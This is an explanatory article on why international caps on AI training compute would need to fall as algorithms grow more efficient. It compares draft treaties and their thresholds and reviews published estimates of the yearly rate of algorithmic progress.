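# Lowering international training-compute caps as AI algorithms become more efficient

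## Why a fixed compute cap loosens over time

A training-compute cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence model. Several researchers and campaign groups have proposed writing one into an international agreement, to stop the development of AI systems more powerful than people know how to control. No such cap is in force. Most of their drafts acknowledge that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. A cap that prevents dangerous systems when the agreement is signed will therefore not prevent them a few years later unless it is lowered.

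### Training compute and what it predicts

A model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through the training data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion operations a second and therefore performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Some 5,300 of these chips, running continuously at that speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

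Developers can work out the total compute for a training run before they start. A common rule of thumb for current language models counts six floating-point operations (FLOP) for every parameter and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

People disagree about whether training compute should include post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the long first phase, pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed leaving out post-training because it usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of among general models. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and a cap that ignored it would leave a large gap, so it is safer for a treaty to count post-training.

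Training compute is worth limiting because it partly predicts what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which more pre-training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Models with lower error also tend to be more capable, but the link is loose. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* is a note from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It acknowledges that prediction error means little until someone ties it to a real-world ability, and that nobody knows how many FLOP an automated AI researcher would take, let alone a superintelligence. The scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are currently changing.

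### A limit that inspectors can check in advance

The cap limits compute rather than dangerous capabilities because nobody can establish what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Banning the capabilities themselves would be more direct, and MIRI would prefer it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds that evaluators can test only for the dangers they have thought of and will miss the rest.

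A compute limit avoids the timing problem because regulators can apply it to a run's planned size before training begins, without predicting how capable the model will be. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a state whose developers plan a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it beforehand and hand over the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing. Larger chip clusters are allowed only in declared buildings, where inspectors can compare the machines' activity with what the state declared.

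The check still depends on finding the chips, because a developer with a secret data centre declares nothing. The lower the cap, the smaller the secret data centre needed to exceed it.

### A ban and a trigger for duties

A law can use a compute figure as a cap, above which training is forbidden, or as a reporting threshold, above which a developer may proceed after meeting requirements such as notifying an authority, testing the model or accepting monitoring.

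The compute figures in today's laws are reporting thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed notification, security and test-disclosure duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither measure capped the compute a developer could use to train a model.

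This difference affects how far a rule can rely on compute as a proxy. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny before better evidence is used to decide what the developer must do. They argue against using compute alone to determine which safeguards to require. A reporting threshold that catches a harmless model takes up some of the developer's time with paperwork, whereas a cap that catches one keeps everyone from having the model. If a cap lets a dangerous model through, there is no second check unless the treaty provides one. Defenders of a cap accept this crudeness because they think missing even one dangerous model could do so much harm.

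Reporting thresholds also become outdated. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, warned a Californian policy group that legal thresholds based on training compute may become obsolete as algorithms improve. But whether to lower or raise a reporting threshold is debatable. Heim and Koessler cite better algorithms as a reason to lower it, but regulators may also have reasons to raise it. They may learn that models of a given size are harmless, or find that cheaper training has put too many small developers under the rules. The direction is less debatable for a cap meant to keep a particular level of ability out of reach. As long as that aim stays the same, the cap has to be lowered as algorithms improve.

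### How better algorithms loosen the number

Suppose that when a treaty takes effect, training a model of a given ability requires C0 FLOP. As researchers improve network design, training methods and data selection, this requirement falls. Algorithmic efficiency, E(t), is the factor by which it has fallen by time t. E starts at 1 and reaches 3 when the same ability requires a third of the original compute. The rate of algorithmic progress, g, is the factor by which E grows each year. If g is constant, E(t) = g^t, with t in years.

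Effective compute expresses the same thing from the developer's side. A run of C FLOP at time t achieves what C × E(t) FLOP would have achieved with the algorithms of the starting date, and that product is its effective compute. For a cap to keep the same grip, the largest lawful run must always have the same effective compute:

C(t) × E(t) = C0

and therefore

C(t) = C0 / E(t).

Scher and colleagues use a g of 3, though measured values vary considerably and MIRI suspects that recent progress has been much faster. At that rate, E is 3 × 3 = 9 after two years. A cap left at 10^24 FLOP would then permit models that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train at the start. To keep the cap equally strict, the parties would have had to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

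DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Both runs would exceed a cap of 10^24. If both models used the algorithms available at the starting date, then at g = 3 a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the unchanged cap after one year and gpt-oss-120B after about eighteen months, so the treaty would delay models this capable but not prevent them.

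Nine times the effective compute does not make a model nine times as capable, since error falls slowly as compute grows, according to scaling laws. The formula also simplifies by using a single E for every ability, when a new training method may help a great deal with mathematics but hardly at all with conversation.

A fixed cap would keep working only if algorithmic progress stopped. Scher and colleagues therefore pair their cap with a ban on much research into better AI algorithms. If the ban worked perfectly, g would fall to 1, E would stay constant and the cap would not need to change. If the ban worked only partly, the cap would still have to fall, but more slowly.

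Better hardware, unlike better algorithms, does not allow a more capable model under a fixed FLOP cap, because an operation on a new chip does the same work as an operation on an old one. But as hardware price-performance (the amount of computation a dollar buys) rises, more developers can afford to reach the cap, and they can hide more easily. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would need two years at full speed to complete it; chips twice as fast would need one year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce such agreements, makes the same distinction between the two trends. Algorithmic progress forces the threshold down, while hardware progress makes any given threshold harder to police, a problem that lowering the threshold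 does not solve.

### From a magazine essay to draft treaties

The idea of lowering a compute cap over time goes back at least to March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME magazine. He called for a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would lower the cap over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms. He did not specify the initial cap or how quickly it should fall.

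Later that year, Miotti (2023) proposed a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, that would forbid AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. He writes in his summary that both numbers "will need to be lowered over time". In the articles, he recognises that dangerous systems will take less computation as algorithms improve, and he has the parties meet at least once a year to review the ban, but he does not oblige anyone to lower its threshold.

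Other proposals followed, with very different numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Four focus on verification and don't specify a threshold. The table below lists the other four, along with Miotti's earlier treaty. *A Narrow Path* is a plan by Miotti and several colleagues for keeping humanity safe from AI for at least twenty years, and the table uses the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten report for it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre set out his scheme in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*. The last column uses gpt-oss-120B, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, as a common point of comparison.

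| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Duties above | gpt-oss-120B against the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP (regulation and safeguards) | 5 times over |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (declaration, approval, monitoring) | 5 times over |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP in Koopmanschap and Barten's list; in the paper, an example | 10^25 FLOP (closer scrutiny, as an example) | half, if 10^25 is a ban |
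| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 0.5% |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP, on all compute behind an output | 10^25 FLOP (reporting) | 0.5% or more |

Koopmanschap and Barten's list does not always match the proposals themselves. It gives 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. They do want to halt training above some critical threshold, but in discussing thresholds they give 10^25 as an example of a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and say crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". The list also gives 10^25 as Aguirre's licensing threshold, but his chapter asks only for a report to a regulator.

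Caps with the same number are also not always equally strict. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training in shorter, less precise formats, so his treaty would need a conversion rule. Scher and colleagues provide one, which takes the higher of two counts: the total converted to 16-bit operations, or the number of operations in whatever format the developer used. Aguirre's count is the broadest. An appendix to Keep the Future Human adds up the computation used to prepare the data, train the model and produce its answers. If another AI model wrote some of the training data, that model's share is included too. His cap of 10^27 is therefore tighter than the same figure applied to training alone.

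Several proposals also limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path* would forbid speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100 chips, and Aguirre would cap the rate at which a model computes its outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. These limits restrict how fast someone could break the rules or run a finished system. Like the caps on total FLOP, they don't account for how much ability each operation yields.

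Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so the two strictest drafts would forbid new training runs of a size that was already common. MIRI deliberately set its cap far below the frontier to leave a margin for error. The gap between that cap and the leading models of 2026 is hard to estimate because developers seldom publish their compute totals. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has roughly quadrupled each year since 2010, and on that trend the gap has widened.

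The most permissive ban sets its cap a thousand times higher than the strictest. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), progress covers that gap in a little over six years, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP left unchanged for that long would permit roughly what a cap of 10^27 FLOP permits on its first day. A cap also starts to loosen before its treaty takes effect. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. At the same rate of progress, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve as much as 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP did when MIRI chose the cap.

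## What a falling cap is meant to hold constant

Dividing the initial cap by algorithmic efficiency, C(t) = C0 / E(t), holds the effective compute of the largest lawful training run constant for as long as the treaty lasts. Some supporters of a cap would instead let models improve until they approach the point where they could do catastrophic harm, and others want models to keep improving, but more slowly. Negotiators can therefore agree on g, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and still disagree about next year's cap.

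To cover all these aims, let A(t) stand for the largest effective compute the parties are willing to permit at time t. The cap is then

C(t) = A(t) / E(t).

Measurement supplies E, but A is a political choice.

### Three targets and the caps they require

Suppose a treaty starts with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, g is 3, and the best model at signing took 10^24 FLOP to train. The last assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but the strictest drafts set the starting cap well below the compute used to train the best existing models.

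Under a freeze, nobody may train a model more capable than today's best. A stays at 10^24, and the cap falls to a third of its value every year, starting at once.

A danger line permits models better than today's as long as they stay below the level at which a model could do catastrophic harm. Suppose reaching that level would take M times the effective compute of today's best model. A cap of 10^24 then remains safe until E has grown to M, which takes ln M / ln g years (ln is the natural logarithm). The parties can leave the cap unchanged for 2.1 years if M is 10, or 4.2 years if M is 100. After that, they have to cut it by two thirds a year, as under a freeze.

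A falling cap can let effective compute grow by a chosen factor r each year, where r is lower than it would be without a treaty. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the cap after t years is C(t) = C0 × (r/g)^t, where C0 is the initial cap. With r = 1.5 and g = 3, the cap halves every year.

| Years after signing | Freeze at today's best | Danger line, M = 10 | Danger line, M = 100 | Chosen pace, r = 1.5 |
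|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |

After five years, the strictest cap in the table is a hundred times lower than the loosest, although every column uses the same g. A wide margin before the danger line delays the cuts but doesn't make them less steep. If the cap instead lets effective compute grow at a chosen pace, the parties can still reach the danger line. At r = 1.5, effective compute reaches ten times its starting value after 5.7 years, which puts it at the line if M is 10. A pace rule therefore needs a stopping point, or some reason to think that the extra years will make crossing the line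 less dangerous.

Under the formula, the effective compute that a cap allows stays constant only if r = g. If a treaty fixes the cap and has no rule for changing it, the parties have implicitly chosen to let effective compute grow as fast as AI researchers improve their algorithms.

### Why MIRI starts at 10^24 FLOP

MIRI says its main goal is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially adding to the risk of catastrophe, so it defines the limit by danger. It considers a freeze at current capabilities as an alternative, and thinks this might suit someone worried about job losses, since even small improvements on current models could put people out of work. MIRI's own concern is superintelligence, or any other AI too dangerous to accept. It hopes this level lies above the best existing models but doesn't know how far above. As a precaution, it recommends keeping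 new models below today's frontier, which makes its starting cap stricter than a freeze would require.

MIRI has some reasons to fear that the margin is small. AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons. There are anecdotal reports of AI speeding up research inside those companies, and OpenAI has announced plans for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIRI is especially worried about AI that can do AI research because its treaty also restricts such research, and a widely available automated researcher would make those restrictions harder to verify. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

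Other considerations favor a higher cap. MIRI says a cap that is too low would forgo a huge amount of value. A high cap is also easier to police, because inspectors will notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP much sooner than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24. MIRI decided not to give this advantage much weight. But it set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP rather than lower, so that hobbyists and people doing ordinary computing would not break the rules by accident.

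MIRI calls the result a gamble, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that nobody can build superintelligence within the cap of 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. The second is that illicit research will not make superintelligence possible with 10^22 FLOP, the most anyone may use without monitoring. If superintelligence would take ten times the cap with the old algorithms, illicit researchers would need a thousandfold gain in efficiency to build it without exceeding the unmonitored limit. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), that takes a little over six years. The ban on research should slow this down, but hardly anyone can say by how much.

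Starting below the frontier also gives the parties time before the first cut. If the best model at signing had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, algorithmic progress would need 4.2 years to make an equally capable model possible under a cap left at 10^24. Governments that dislike cutting the cap could be tempted to wait that long, but waiting would use up the margin that MIRI intended as protection in case the danger threshold is lower than hoped.

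Parties that overestimate the margin can cross the danger line without noticing. In the simple case above, suppose they believe M is 100 when it is really 10. If they leave the cap alone, they cross the danger line after 2.1 years. They believe they are safe for another 2.1 years, by which time the largest lawful run has ten times the effective compute of the danger level. If they underestimate M instead, they lose the benefits of some safe models. As long as nobody can estimate M, cautious parties with a danger line in mind will behave much as if they wanted a freeze. MIRI suggests that if the treaty really did stop progress in algorithms and data, researchers might be able to resolve this uncertainty by using scaling laws to make solid predictions about what larger runs would produce.

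The choice of target also affects existing models. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using models made before it took effect, including those above 10^24 FLOP, and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. This is compatible with keeping AI below a dangerous level of capability that is still some way off, but not with a strict freeze on capabilities, because developers could improve the best existing model. A freeze would need a much lower limit on post-training from the start, and that limit would have to fall as post-training methods improved.

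### Plan A and a chosen pace

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed proposal for a chosen pace, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo says in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. He and his colleagues want the benefits of better AI, but more slowly.

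In the story, compute-intensive AI research stops for about six months in 2029, a pause the *AI 2040 transparency plan* likens to MIRI's proposal, and training then resumes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but speaks here only for himself, describes the rule from the early 2030s as a moving ceiling on capabilities. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human minds, which gives the pace rule the stopping point it needs. They use that AI to work out how to make anything stronger safe.

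Alexander argues for moving rather than freezing because he doubts a freeze would last. Treaties lapse, as the New START limits on nuclear weapons did in 2026 after Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. The plan also estimates that a state could hide about 1.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Alexander concludes that if a freeze will eventually fail, the parties should get what they want from the agreement before it does.

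In this account the ceiling applies to what models can do, and total compute can grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes figures from one of the plan's supplements, in which the world's stock of AI compute rises about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. The chips sit in data centres that both sides can audit, with arrangements to destroy them if the deal collapses.

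The plan slows progress by holding back algorithms instead. Companies must publish their methods, and the governments can then agree to ban those they consider dangerous. Companies also have less reason to fund research when they cannot keep their discoveries to themselves, which the AI Futures Project considers an advantage. Openness also lets regulators set more precise rules. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a central regulator that cannot see the research would be limited to coarse rules such as compute caps.

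In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project says it expects some algorithmic progress to continue under the plan and has included this in its model. It also says that researchers probably cannot make AI safe without finding better algorithms along the way. Forethought therefore slightly overstates the plan when it describes it as a pause in software progress from about 2030.

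The growth of effective compute depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress continues. If the largest training run grows in step with the stock of chips, fivefold a year, effective compute would grow fivefold a year with no algorithmic progress and fifteenfold at g = 3. In recent years, the largest runs have quadrupled annually on Heim and Koessler's estimate, so the same g gives about twelvefold growth. Without real restraint on algorithms, effective compute would therefore grow faster in the early 2030s under Plan A than it has recently. That growth might still be slower than in an intelligence explosion, which the plan is meant to avoid.

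One participant in the same discussion doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. At half speed, three years' progress would take six, so g would fall from 3 to about 1.7 and effective compute would still grow almost ninefold a year. Another participant reports that a member of the team conceded on a podcast that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation, not just from transparency.

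The parties can turn the same aim into a compute cap. If they started at 10^24 FLOP and wanted effective compute to grow fivefold a year, they could raise the cap to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP after three years if algorithms did not improve. At g = 3, they could raise it only to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The cap rises in both cases because r, at 5, is greater than g. It needs to fall only when the parties want slower progress than better algorithms alone would deliver.

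Forethought would reverse the plan by banning new compute and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. It concedes that growth through compute is probably safer in one respect, since developers could rely on large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot read. Better software is also more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects. But large stocks of chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer, but leans towards software because governments could add chips later, whereas undoing a chip build-up would mean destroying valuable data centres. Under Forethought's plan, a compute cap could stay flat, or fall if algorithms improved faster than the parties wanted.

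Whoever sets a pace also has to decide what to measure. Effective compute is convenient in a formula, but voters and ministers care about what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a possible link between the two through the "time horizon", a measure of the length of task an AI system can complete. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. The paper also argues that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Two model families are thin evidence for a treaty, though, and AI whose time horizon grows slowly might still improve quickly at other things, such as designing a pathogen.

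A domestic version of the idea avoids some of these problems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government measure the capabilities of leading models and use the results to adjust its rules on how companies allocate compute. It also suggests limiting the capability of the models companies use to automate AI research, and perhaps raising that limit over time. Its best guess at a simple rule would let companies use only models for this that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A waiting period needs no estimate of g, but it only delays a model's use in research and doesn't prevent companies from training it.

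### Should the number ever go up?

The usual reasons for raising a compute figure, that it covers harmless models and too many developers, apply to reporting thresholds. The number of models covered is already a practical problem. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Each model adds to the reports officials must read. Lowering the threshold to follow algorithmic progress would cover even more models, so regulators have good reason to raise it and concentrate on the largest ones.

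A ban doesn't create this kind of work, because officials have no paperwork to process for runs that never happen. Treaty negotiators can use the forecast to estimate how much training they would forbid, which is a drawback of the ban, but not how many officials they would need. The monitoring rules for runs below the cap do create work. Under a freeze at g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to MIRI's monitoring level of 10^22 after 4.2 years. To keep monitoring runs down to a hundredth of the cap, the parties would have to lower that level too, to about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP after four years. A single Nvidia A100 chip at full speed would reach that in less than five days, so inspectors would be dealing with the hobbyists MIRI wanted to leave alone.

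Evidence that models are harmless carries over better, but only for some targets. It is irrelevant to a strict freeze, which forbids better models whether or not they are dangerous. It matters a great deal for a danger line, because it suggests that M is larger than the parties assumed and that they could raise the cap. This evidence is harder to get under a ban than under a reporting threshold, which lets developers keep training larger models that regulators can learn from. Under a ban, nobody can lawfully train the models that would show whether the cap is too strict. Older models above the cap can still provide evidence about today's frontier, and MIRI would allow special exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, but neither would provide much evidence about models well beyond that frontier.

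Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a different reason to worry less about cheaper training. Greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given capability (the access effect), but it also lets developers who already have the most compute get further with it (the performance effect). The best-resourced developers therefore tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and they can warn others and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This is an argument for using a reporting threshold to watch the leaders closely rather than to cover every small developer as costs fall.

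Under a global cap, lawful developers cannot use their extra compute to train beyond the limit, so the performance effect stops helping the leaders. The access effect continues, making it easier for a secret project to catch up. The first developer to reach a new dangerous capability might then be one that is breaking the treaty, with nobody ahead of it preparing defences. Models trained before the ban would give defenders a lead for a while. With a best model of 10^26 FLOP and g = 3, anyone training at 10^24 would need 4.2 years to match it. After that, the risk of being overtaken is a reason to let monitored developers advance at a chosen pace, ahead of hidden ones, rather than impose a freeze. It does not support leaving the cap unchanged during a freeze. This reasoning applies only to dangers that a few years' warning can help with, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and not to an AI that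 nobody can contain once it exists.

Lowering the cap can also hurt developers who obey the rules. If everyone has the latest algorithms, lowering the cap in step with efficiency gains takes no capability away from them, because they can still train a model as good as the best permitted on the first day, and more cheaply. But MIRI expects inspectors to check monitored runs against a list of permitted algorithms, all of them older than the agreement. Lawful developers would then stay at E = 1 while illicit researchers found better methods. If the parties responded after two years by cutting the cap to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer who had followed every rule would lose eight ninths of the effective compute available at the start, while operators of secret data centres would ignore the new cap as they had ignored the old one. If inspectors can enforce the list, it makes more sense to lower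 the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, because nobody checks which algorithms developers use in runs below it.

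## How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

A treaty that lowers its cap to offset algorithmic progress needs a value for g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Researchers have published values from about 3 to about 60. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites this range. If g is 3, the compute needed falls to a tenth in about two years. If g is 60, that takes less than seven months.

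Measurement error explains part of the spread. To estimate g, a researcher needs to know how much compute went into each of many models, how capable each one is and when it came out. Companies often keep their compute secret. Capability is hard to track over time because AI models master most benchmarks (standard tests) within a year or two, and a test that every model passes no longer shows which is more capable. But researchers have also measured different things under the same name, so some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data.

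### From image recognition to language

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source image models and measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, a g of about 1.7. Epoch AI, a research group that supplies the AI model data for most later estimates, explains in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that such results depend heavily on the performance target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so a newer design seems to save little. A hard target might take the old design an enormous amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from algorithms.

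The figure of 3 that Scher and colleagues use in their draft treaty matches the standard estimate for language models, which comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law for the error L that a model makes in predicting text:

L = L0 + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. L0 is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

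N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y0))

Here Y is the year of the model and Y0 is a reference year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer who wants the same error a year later needs e^(p+q) times less compute. We call this factor g. Fitting the equations to language models from 2012 to 2023 gave a g of about 3, which means the compute needed halved about every eight months. Over the whole period, it fell roughly 22,000-fold.

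The 95% interval, recalculated later with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64. The original estimate was therefore imprecise, and the much higher estimates published since then don't contradict it.

The fit also assumes, falsely, that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equations cannot separate the effects of the two on model quality. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argues that correcting for this could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay that gives his own views. Whitfill and his co-authors nonetheless arrived at 3 a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

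### One capability scale, several answers

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead of prediction error. Because each benchmark is useful for only a short time, the paper combines 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal. Two AI models can then be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. On this scale, the first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

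To get from capability to efficiency, they related each model's capability score S to its training compute F:

S = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute increases capability when the algorithms and data stay the same. The term b covers what compute does not explain, which is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, reaching the same score takes e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

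Estimating k requires families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes. The researchers had enough data on three families: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. Among the models that were the most capable at their release, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

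Used alone, the Llama family gives an answer of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. When k is low, compute seems to help less, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to discard it.

The central figure also depends on which models represent the state of the art. The most capable model at a given date may have an ordinary recipe and a huge budget. When the researchers instead followed the models with the highest b, those that got the most out of their compute, g rose from 6 to 9. They tried several other methods on essentially the same data:

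| Method | Central g | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from model families, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from model families, models with the highest b | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Most capable models, with distilled models included | 5 | 2 to 40 |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
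| Cheapest models to match each capability level | 10 | 2 to 400 |

(A distilled model is one that learns partly from the outputs of a larger model.)

The two lowest figures have narrow ranges but a known bias. Newer models tend to have more compute as well as better algorithms, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. This makes k too high and g too low. The single regression also has difficulty separating the effects of compute and algorithms, which grew together, and here it produced the highest central estimate. A treaty body could get a rate anywhere from 2.7 to 20 from this dataset.

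### Matching an old model cheaply

The last method in the table tracks the models that reach a given capability level with the least training compute. Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, used it as his main method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each level on the index, he listed the models from March 2023 to September 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives g for that level.

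The median across levels was 16. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted more was 57, which he rounds to 60. Individual levels ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000.

The steepest line begins in February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Algorithms didn't improve tenfold in a week, so much of the difference probably reflects how much compute xAI used. After a critic raised the problem, Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model trained with a lot of compute. The weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure to use.

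The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. It always picks the model with the lowest estimated training compute so far, so one estimate that is far too low can determine the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a factor of about 200 a year because of a few wrong entries. The index may also favor newer models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023.

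Taking other studies into account, Scher expects g to be about 20 for the coming year, rather than 60, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. He predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. His critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a fall of almost thirteenfold, and agreed that 3 a year was too low for this kind of progress.

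Ho and colleagues had put their own version of the method in an appendix because they considered it less reliable. Scher replies that their preferred method estimates its crucial slope, k, from just 12 models. Both criticisms are fair, because 12 models is a small sample and the appendix method sets each line using a few models that took unusually little or unusually much compute to train.

### Two answers from the same models

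The two approaches would differ even with perfect data. Scher measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a leading model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in what leading developers can achieve that comes from better algorithms rather than extra compute. It is harder to measure because it depends on the results of training runs that never happened, such as one in 2012 that used that year's methods to train an enormous model. Researchers have to estimate those results from scaling laws.

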